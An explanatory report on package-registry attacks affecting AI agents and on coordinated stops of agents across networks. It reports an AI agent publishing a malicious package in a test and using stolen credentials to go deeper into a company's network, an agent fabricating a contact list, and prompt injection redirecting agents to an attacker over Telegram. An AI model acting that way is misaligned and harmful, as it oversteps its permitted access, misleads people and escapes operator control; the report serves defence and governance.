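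PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Attackers used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version automatically.

Agents' tools often come from the same registries. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside software and data. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and developers usually use npm or PyPI to distribute servers that run on the user's own computer. A bad package can also interfere with tools directly. In February 2026, a malicious program that spread through npm added rogue MCP servers to the settings of AI coding assistants, according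 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

AI systems now help write many of these tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, searched the public code of 19,388 MCP servers for traces of AI coding assistants. It found them in 28% of the servers, and those servers supplied 36% of the 177,436 tools. Among new servers, the share with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

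The true share is probably higher, because many developers leave no trace of the assistant they used. But a server counted if it had even one trace, such as an assistant's settings file, so the figures don't show how much of the code an AI system wrote or whether a person checked it. Developers who use the same coding model could publish separate tools with the same flaw, and removing one tool would leave the flaw in the others.

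### Two incidents

In September 2025 a worm, a program that copies itself from one system to another, spread through npm. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the worm on 14 September. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Removing the packages prevented further downloads, and blocking the uploads interrupted the worm's copying. But the attackers returned, and by December GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) described a campaign of several waves.

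The other incident began when an AI agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's network.

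Early in the test, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that the registry was part of the simulation. An agent's own judgement was therefore a poor substitute for a check at the registry. This account comes from Anthropic, which was arranging an independent review when it published the account.

### Verified publishing and short-lived credentials

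Many attacks on existing packages begin with a stolen password or a stolen token, which is a code that lets software publish without a password. A registry can make stolen credentials less useful by requiring a second factor, such as a hardware key. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishers since the start of 2024.

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, in which an automated system uploads a release but a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before it becomes public. In June, GitHub began placing a 72-hour hold on high-impact npm accounts when someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. The hold gives the real owner time to notice a takeover before the intruder can publish.

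Partial adoption could still help against a worm. Suppose the branching ratio is 1.5, meaning each infected package leads to an average of 1.5 more, so the outbreak keeps growing. If half of the maintainers, spread at random, require a second factor that the worm can't supply, the ratio falls to 0.75. The outbreak then dies out, with an average of four infected packages for each starting package, including the starting package itself. But a second factor doesn't stop anyone from opening a new account, as the Anthropic model did, and a maintainer who approves every release without looking adds little protection.

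Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages without storing a long-lived token. The maintainer registers an automated build system with the registry. For each release, that system proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. PyPI introduced this in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. GitHub planned to limit the lifetime of npm's remaining publishing tokens to seven days.

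A token that expires after seven days still works for three and a half days on average if stolen at a random moment, long enough for a worm that spreads within hours. The seven-day limit is more useful against old, forgotten tokens.

### Signed releases

A signed release carries a signed record of the code repository and build system that produced it. npm introduced these records in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) compared npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found that only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had such a record for their latest release.

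Installers can compare these records over time. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the setting on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of the failures were caused by a single security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. The setting also blocked 7.6% of a sample of recently updated packages.

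It also can't detect most attacks, because it needs an earlier release with stronger evidence. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had one. In a separate reconstruction of past attacks, pnpm flagged 17 malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and pass the check.

A malicious release can carry a valid signature. In August 2026 another worm, ChainDrop, began with a release that attackers sent through a package's normal build system. The release used trusted publishing and carried a valid signed record, according to OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*. The record correctly identified where the release came from, but the attackers already controlled the build process.

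### Quarantine

A registry can quarantine a suspicious release, which blocks new downloads while someone investigates. In the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. In a related attack on the telnyx package, reports from trusted users triggered the quarantine automatically, 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM was quarantined sooner, 2 hours 31 minutes after its upload, but two attacks are too few to show whether automation speeds up the response.

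Faster automatic blocking would also stop more harmless releases. According to GitHub, npm receives more than 30,000 new packages a day and hundreds contain malicious code, so a person reviews each detection before the registry acts. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of releases, it would interrupt about 300 legitimate ones a day. If AI agents published more packages, reviewers would have more work even at the same error rate.

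Quarantine doesn't remove copies that users have already installed or invalidate stolen credentials. Those credentials may also give access to accounts at other registries, so one registry may not be able to end an outbreak alone.

### A waiting period before installation

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. Suppose 10,000 agents each check for updates once a day, at times spread evenly over 24 hours, and the registry quarantines a malicious version 3 hours 42 minutes after it is published, as in the telnyx attack. Without a waiting period, about 1,540 agents (3.7/24 of them) would install that version, while a one-day wait would prevent all of them from installing it.

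The same rule delays an urgent security fix. The table compares the two effects and adds an attack that goes unnoticed for two days.

| | No wait | One-day wait | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that install a bad version withdrawn after 3 hours 42 minutes | 1,540 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents that install a bad version withdrawn after two days | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Average time until an agent installs a security fix | 12 hours | 36 hours | 84 hours |

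If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a three-day wait before installing the fix leaves each agent exposed seven times as long as no wait. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, therefore exempts security updates from its waiting period. The exemption should depend on a warning from someone other than the package's publisher, since an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The tool will still delay a security fix if nobody has recorded it as one.

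Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. In an earlier count by the security engineer William Woodruff, reported in *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Both counts rely on documented attacks, so they may miss those that stayed hidden for longer.

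They also assume that people would have discovered the attacks just as quickly if more users had waited. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that users who wait rely on others to install the release and discover the problem. This is partly right, since 13 users reported the bad LiteLLM versions. But registries and security companies also scan new releases, so detection wouldn't stop if ordinary users waited. An operator with thousands of agents could let a few isolated test systems install each version early, which would provide some warning without exposing the rest.

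The data on actual use mostly covers adoption. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's optional waiting period by the end of April 2026, about ten months after its release. Seven days was the most common choice. The study did not measure whether those projects installed fewer malicious packages. In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default. This will probably increase adoption more than advice did, just as default settings did more than advice to spread Jacobson's changes to TCP.

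### Have the reforms reduced attacks?

There is no good evidence yet that the reforms have made attacks rarer. GitHub's account of its changes up to July 2026 describes many new protections but gives no figures on their results. In August 2026, the ChainDrop worm infected 444 packages, according to ITPro, not far below the 500 or more that GitHub removed in September 2025. The size of the outbreak is uncertain, since ITPro reports 1,381 infected versions and OpenNET reports 2,212.

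This doesn't show that the protections failed, because several were optional, attackers had improved their software, and nobody knows how far the worm would have spread without them. A better test would compare similar packages with and without a protection such as staged publishing, but maintainers who choose it may be more careful in other ways. GitHub could avoid that problem by requiring the protection for randomly chosen groups of packages at different times.

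### Why web browsers ignored failed revocation checks

Revocation means withdrawing a key, permission, package or tool so that others stop accepting it. Website certificates show why this is difficult. A company called a certificate authority signs a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular website. If a thief steals the matching private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects visitors only if their browsers receive notice of the revocation.

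Browsers originally downloaded lists of revoked certificates or checked each certificate with the authority that issued it. Checking each certificate slowed page loading and showed the authority which site the person was visiting. Sometimes the check failed because the authority's server was down or a hotel's wifi blocked the request until the guest logged in. Refusing to load the page in these cases would have made working websites unreachable, so most browsers loaded it anyway.

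An attacker who could intercept a browser's connection could often block the reply to its revocation check too, so the check worked in ordinary conditions but failed during the attack it was meant to stop. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making most of these checks in 2012. In 2015, Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that browsers often didn't check for revocation, and that no mobile browser did.

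Browsers now download some revocation information in advance, and the industry has also shortened certificates' lives. A browser can check an expiry date against the clock without a message from the authority. The table shows the maximum lifetimes, including those already agreed for later years. It also shows how long a stolen key would remain useful on average if the theft happened at a random moment and nobody revoked the certificate.

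| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days | 413 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

Short certificate lifetimes became practical because free software could renew certificates automatically. Short lifetimes also make websites more dependent on the authority that issues the certificates. If a site renews a 47-day certificate two weeks before it expires, it can keep working through a two-week outage at the authority, but a site with a one-day certificate can withstand an outage of hours at most.

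### Agents' keys

A company can limit how long a malfunctioning agent can publish packages by giving it a key that expires quickly, such as after an hour. If the company refuses to renew the key, the agent loses its access within the hour, even if no registry checks for revocations. With a key that lasts a year, the company would have to revoke it and hope that every registry learns of the revocation. Operators who sign web requests could also use short-lived keys, since Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key.

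Shorter key lifetimes can make an outage at the issuer more damaging. If the issuer is down for two hours, every agent with a one-hour key stops working. When it returns, the agents may all request new keys at once, much as expired leases overwhelmed an AWS system in October 2025. Agents could renew at random times in the first half of each key's lifetime, which would spread out the requests and leave at least 30 minutes to recover from a failure.

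Some keys will always last longer, so direct revocation remains useful. Since June 2026, large organisations on GitHub have been able to cancel all of a user's credentials at once. When a system can't check whether a key is still valid, the safest response depends on the action. Delaying a package's publication for an hour usually does little harm, so the system can refuse that request, but blocking an agent from reading a public page adds almost no protection.

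### Agents' tools

Removing a tool from a registry doesn't disable the copies that agents have already installed. Other tools run on their developer's server, where the developer can change the code without publishing a new version, so a waiting period for new versions wouldn't apply. These servers are often short-lived. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of confirmed MCP servers disappeared between two scans about 72 hours apart. Of the servers it tested more closely, 91.8% didn't use OAuth to control access, though some may have been open on purpose.

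Even a careful review before installation may soon be out of date. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular task. If a skill downloads other software each time it runs, the code that runs next month may differ from what the reviewer saw. A lock file reduces this risk by recording the exact version and a fingerprint of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. But the operator must then update the file for each security fix, or the agent will keep using the faulty version.

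A registry could approve one exact version of a tool for a limited time, and the agent's software would refuse to use it after the approval expired. The right period would depend on what the tool can do. Approval for a tool that makes payments might last a day, while approval for one that reads weather forecasts could last a month. There appears to be no published trial of expiring approvals for agents' tools.

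## Who could stop agents across many networks at once?

No company or public body could stop all AI agents at once. US stock exchanges can halt trading together because the same rule binds them all, but no such rule covers the shops, websites, payment systems and software registries that agents use. An operator can stop its own agents, and a marketplace can suspend its members. A wider stop would depend on voluntary cooperation among organisations that may never have dealt with each other.

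### How the power to stop agents shrinks

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that apply when two agents interact. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls all the agents. Under "federated governance", several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, as sellers on a marketplace do. In "open environments", no authority covers all the agents.

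Suppose a fault in a popular price-comparison tool makes agents place the same order repeatedly. A company that runs all the affected agents can shut them down, provided the shutdown signal also reaches any agents they have started. Reid and colleagues recommend giving the agents started this way a time limit, so that any the signal misses eventually stop on their own.

If the agents belong to 50 companies on one marketplace, the marketplace can slow or suspend them all. But it can't see what they do elsewhere, and once a seller has accepted an order, the buyer can't cancel it without the seller's agreement. The marketplace also can't slow or suspend agents on the open internet.

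| Setting | Who can order a stop | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | The organisation, for all its agents | Deals already made with outsiders |
| Several under agreed rules | Whoever the rules name, within the shared system | Members' agents on other systems |
| No common authority | Each operator, for its own agents | Everyone else's agents |

The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, offers a small example of a platform's power. In mid-2025 one of its agents made up a list of 93 contacts. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. After months of similar fabrications, the Village banned the agent that had made up the list. As Reid and colleagues point out, such a ban works only on the operator's own platform.

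Companies can also misjudge which setting they are in. A customer-service agent designed to serve people may already be dealing with customers' agents, which the company cannot stop.

### How many agents would have to stop?

A stop doesn't have to reach every agent to end a cascade. If it reaches a share c of the agents, chosen at random, the branching ratio falls from n to n × (1 − c). To bring that below 1, the stop needs

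c > 1 − 1/n.

The stop has to reach just over a third of the agents at n = 1.5, two thirds at n = 3, and 90% at n = 10.

Careful operators are easier to reach, so the agents that stop would not be a random sample. Suppose each action triggers three more on average (n = 3) and the stop reaches 90% of agents, but the other 10% account for half of all triggered actions. Then n falls only to 1.5, and the cascade keeps growing because n is still above 1.

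Speed matters as much as coverage. If each action triggers an average of n = 1.5 more and each round takes a minute, one action leads to about 58 in the tenth round and about 3,300 in the twentieth. Every ten minutes of delay multiplies the number of actions per round by about 58, until the supply of agents runs short.

### Three ideas for a wider stop

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. The proposal is meant for a future network much larger than today's. The market would be a sandbox, an environment whose connections to the outside world all pass through monitored gates.

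| Part of the design | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A rapid rise in transactions between agents, volatility, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of new tools made by agents |
| Mild response | Higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular fast agents or one part of the market |
| Strongest response | A pause in all non-essential agent activity |
| Restart | Full activity resumes after analysis has classified the problem and, if necessary, someone has contained it |

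The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, reports no tests, and doesn't specify which activities are essential. Ordering medicine for a hospital presumably is, but somebody would have to draw up a list of essential activities before an emergency, and many operators would want theirs included.

Reid and colleagues consider failures that spread beyond a single market, through registries, identity services and marketplaces with different owners. They call for conventions on halts and rollback (returning systems to an earlier state), but present this as an open problem and offer no design. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, registries can restore old versions, and security teams have procedures for handling incidents together. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these measures.

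Rollback is harder to coordinate than a halt. Suppose a faulty version of the price-comparison tool appears at 10:00, and the registry restores the old version at 10:20. A second registry copied the faulty version at 10:15 and will keep offering it until somebody tells its staff. An agent also used the faulty version at 10:10 to order 40 coffee grinders, and the shop has told its warehouse to ship them. After the tool is restored, somebody still has to cancel the order and separately stop the delivery. Returning every system to its 10:00 state would also erase customers' good orders since then.

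The Bank of England's idea is at an even earlier stage. In her June speech, Breeden said that simulation work, including Project Logos's simulated market, could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Computer Weekly headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound more like a plan than it is.

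The UK pauses trading in single shares but, unlike the US, has no rule that halts the whole market when prices fall far enough. Such a halt can begin without anyone knowing why prices fell. A stop aimed at faulty AI models would let other traders continue, but someone would first have to establish, probably within minutes, that the models were at fault.

| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
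| US market-wide circuit breakers | Rule in force, for US shares |
| Tiered circuit breakers for an agent market | Proposal, untested |
| Halts and rollback across shared infrastructure | Call for conventions, with no design yet |
| Market-wide stop if AI models fail | Question for study |

### Telling agents from people

Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to register a cryptographic identity, tied to its legal owner, before entering the market. That solves the problem inside a sandbox that controls entry, but it doesn't help on the open web, where operators can leave their agents undeclared. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents also increasingly pass the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

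Even someone who can count the agents may not know whom to contact. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

Stock exchanges halt trading for everyone, so they don't need to single out agents. A 15-minute halt in share trading is tolerable, but stopping all orders would be very costly for shops. Agents made less than 1% of purchases on Black Friday in 2026, so stopping all orders that day would have blocked more than 99 human purchases for each one by an agent.

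### Choosing thresholds without past data

US regulators could use decades of daily share prices to set their thresholds. There is no comparable record of cascades among AI agents, so a threshold for them would be partly a guess. A sensitive threshold would also cause many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks activity once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would raise about five false alarms a year. If a real cascade happened every two years, there would be about ten false alarms for each real one.

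Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes of narrow, controllable markets, which would at least produce some data. Their graded responses also help, because a false alarm that raises fees for ten minutes does much less harm than one that stops the market. An operator could therefore set a low threshold for the mild response and a high one for a full pause.

They also want the exact triggers to stay hidden and change over time, because advanced agents might otherwise keep their activity just below the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend hidden triggers for shared resources for the same reason. Secrecy may also weaken the rush to act before a halt, since nobody would know exactly where the threshold was, whereas US exchanges publish theirs. But secrecy doesn't help anyone choose the right threshold, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check that the operator applies it fairly.

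### Activity that moves elsewhere

If four of five marketplaces halt, agents with urgent instructions may take their orders to the fifth. If all the orders moved and the marketplaces normally had equal traffic, the fifth would face five times its usual load. Evidence from trading is mixed. In the Flash Crash, orders moved to other US exchanges, while traders in Germany mostly waited for the main exchange to reopen.

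Agents can also leave a platform without their operator's knowledge. The security firm Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an agent open a new chat connection and take orders from an attacker's program over Telegram. A halt on the original platform would not close that connection.

The sandbox is meant to prevent such exits by passing all its channels through gates. Tomašev and colleagues rely on international agreements to keep markets in other countries from becoming safe havens for harmful agents, and they say these agreements may need ways to verify compliance. The agreements would work if countries signed and enforced them, but a country could attract business by refusing.

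### False alarms and sabotage

A mistaken stop can leave tasks half finished. If an AI agent is stopped after booking a non-refundable hotel but before booking the flight, the customer may lose the hotel payment. The operator who ordered the stop might then face claims from thousands of customers. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection that operator would have, which may make people hesitate even when a stop is justified.

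Someone could also cause a stop on purpose. A seller might use hundreds of fake agents to create a burst of transactions that halts a rival's market on its busiest day. An attacker might instead forge the stop message. Researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in Moltbook posts, so agents that obeyed any text presented as an emergency stop would be easy to sabotage. Operators would need signed stop messages, and ordinary software should check the signatures before a language model reads them.

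In reply, Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent overseers and for procedures that let agents resume safely if a stop proves unwarranted. They also acknowledge, without claiming to have solved the problem, that powerful people or the agents themselves could take control of the central system and use it as a weapon.

A time limit on stops would reduce the damage from false alarms. Most US market-wide halts end automatically, whereas the proposed agent market would resume fully only after someone had classified the problem. Waiting for a diagnosis is safer if the fault is real, but after a false alarm it keeps the market restricted until the investigation ends. One compromise would be to let a stop expire unless a second overseer renewed it.

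### What the US stock exchanges have

The SEC has approved nearly identical rules for halting trading on all the US stock exchanges at once. The rules base a halt on one public measure, the S&P 500, and the halt message goes out over data feeds that the exchanges and brokers already use. FINRA also halts share trading outside the exchanges, and the main futures exchange halts its share-index futures. Nobody has to persuade the exchanges to cooperate during a crash, because they accepted the rule in advance and need a licence to operate.

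Since 2022, the rules have also required selected firms to take part in at least one test a year of whether they can receive the messages that halt and restart trading.

AI agents on the open internet have no equivalent of the S&P 500, the index whose sharp falls trigger trading halts across US stock markets. There is also no list of every place where agents can act, and no common channel for a halt message. Their operators don't need a licence that a regulator could withdraw.

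### The Conficker Working Group

In 2009, a voluntary group took on a problem closer to that of stopping agents. It tried to stop Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day the infected computers used the date to generate a list of web addresses, where they looked for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of those addresses to send a command. But researchers who had analyzed the worm's code could compute the same lists in advance, so registries could block the addresses first.

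The Conficker Working Group brought together more than 30 companies, internet registrars, universities and government agencies, according to Route Fifty (2011). Its task grew in April 2009, when a new version of the Conficker worm began to generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 endings, most of them national. Each infected computer tried 500 of these names, so a single one the group missed could reach about 1% of the infected computers that day.

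The Conficker Working Group reported that it had kept Conficker's author from controlling the network of infected computers, but had failed to clean up the millions of computers themselves. Much of the evidence comes from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Nearly everyone the researchers interviewed considered the blocking a success, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, but many of the interviewees had probably taken part in it.

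The success was also incomplete. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, reports in its presentation *Conficker Summary and Review* that the worm began using direct connections between infected computers in early 2009. The worm's author could then reach those computers even when addresses were blocked. In April, another version became active on already infected computers.

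ICANN called trust between the security and domain-name communities critical. The group showed that cooperation without legal force can work across many countries, but the group had advantages that one trying to stop runaway agents would probably lack.

| | US exchanges | Conficker Working Group | Agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A common rule with legal force | Voluntary cooperation | None that covers everyone |
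| What to act on | A fall in a public index | A list of addresses known in advance | No agreed measure |
| Where to act | Licensed trading venues | Domain registries | Many registries, sites, payment systems and model suppliers |
| Time to act | Seconds, automatically | Weeks or months | Possibly minutes |

The group formed in early 2009, after the worm had been spreading for weeks. ICANN (2010) describes nearly a year of containment work, and the blocking was still going on in 2011. A group that started organising after a cascade among agents had begun would almost certainly be too late.

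The companies that supply language models may be the closest equivalent of the domain registries. A supplier can cut off every agent that uses its model over the internet, whichever sites those agents visit. It can't stop agents that run on downloaded copies of a model, and cutting off a popular model would also stop a lot of harmless work.

### Who holds which powers

The strongest legal powers belong to financial authorities, while the bodies that write technical standards for agents can't make anyone adopt them.

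| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days or, if the President does not object, all share trading for up to 90 days | No power over agents that shop, browse or publish code |
| Bank of England | Supervise clearing houses and give orders to major payment systems | The FCA, not the Bank, supervises the UK's stock exchanges |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Coordinate national financial authorities and recommend rules | Its recommendations are not binding |
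| NIST | Publish principles, guidance and tests | Companies can ignore them |
| IETF | Write standards for messages between systems | Adoption is voluntary |

Several of these bodies became more active in 2026, but none of this activity gives anyone the power to stop agents across several kinds of network. On 10 June the FSB began consulting on sound practices for the use of AI in finance, and a week later the leaders of the G7, a group of large economies, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks further. In the UK, a parliamentary committee complained in January that the Bank and the FCA were taking a "wait-and-see approach", and both agreed in April to take further steps, Computer Weekly reports.

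The widest gap is outside finance. If a faulty tool made agents trade shares, market regulators could act on the trading. If it made them flood websites or publish bad software packages, the response would depend on private companies. If it did all three, no body would obviously be in charge.

The firms responsible for agents also have only partial control over them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines UK rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, along with the EU's AI Act. Such rules are generally based on the assumption that people at the regulated firm understand the risks and can control them. But the companies that trained or adapted an autonomous agent's model have much of that knowledge and control. A regulator could order a bank to turn off its agent, but might have no power to make the model's supplier warn other customers.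 Reed and colleagues argue that regulation has to cover those suppliers too, and that supervision after the event is no longer an effective way to manage the risk.

Even operators who want to cooperate appear to have no agreed format for a stop message that many unrelated operators would recognise, and no shared list of round-the-clock contacts. Web Bot Auth lets a website identify which operator sent a request, but a stop message has to travel in the other direction, from the site or an authority to the operator. NIST's principles call for revocable access, which covers only one system at a time.

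### What a rehearsal would test

A rehearsal could begin with a small group of volunteers, such as one marketplace, two payment companies and 200 operators. The organisers would release test agents that place dummy orders at a growing rate, without telling the staff on duty when the test will start. They would then measure four things.

| Measure | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
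| Time to detect | From the first dummy order to the alarm | Staff may expect the exercise |
| Time to reach every operator | From the alarm to the last reply | An automatic reply doesn't prove that an agent has stopped |
| Share of agents reached | The fall in agents' activity at the participating sites | Undeclared agents look like people |
| Safe restart | Duplicate orders and failed requests after the stop | A small test may not produce a surge |

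The number of operators who reply can be a poor guide to the share of agents reached. Suppose 190 of the 200 reply within five minutes, but the other ten run half of the agents. The organisers could report a 95% response, yet only half of the agents would have stopped. Stopping half would end a cascade with a branching ratio of 1.5, but not one with a ratio of 3.

The restart needs as much attention as the stop, because agents that all resume together can overload a server, as clients do after an outage. Organisers could release a tenth of the agents, check for errors and then release the rest in stages. Before resuming, each agent should check its prices, its spending limit and which orders have already gone through. The exercise should also include a deliberate false alarm, to test how quickly the group can cancel an unnecessary stop.

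Reid and colleagues argue that no company can test such a system alone, because none knows how the others' agents will behave. They recommend shared test environments where agents from different organisations interact, and some groups are already building them. The Bank of England has run multi-round exercises in which financial firms learn what the others have done and respond. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely, and to improve their tests of its effects.

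No one appears to have published a rehearsal of stopping AI agents run by unrelated operators. The annual test of the US market-wide halt would be a useful model for checking that messages arrive. A test for agents would also need a second, harder part to work out who should receive the message, which exchanges already know.
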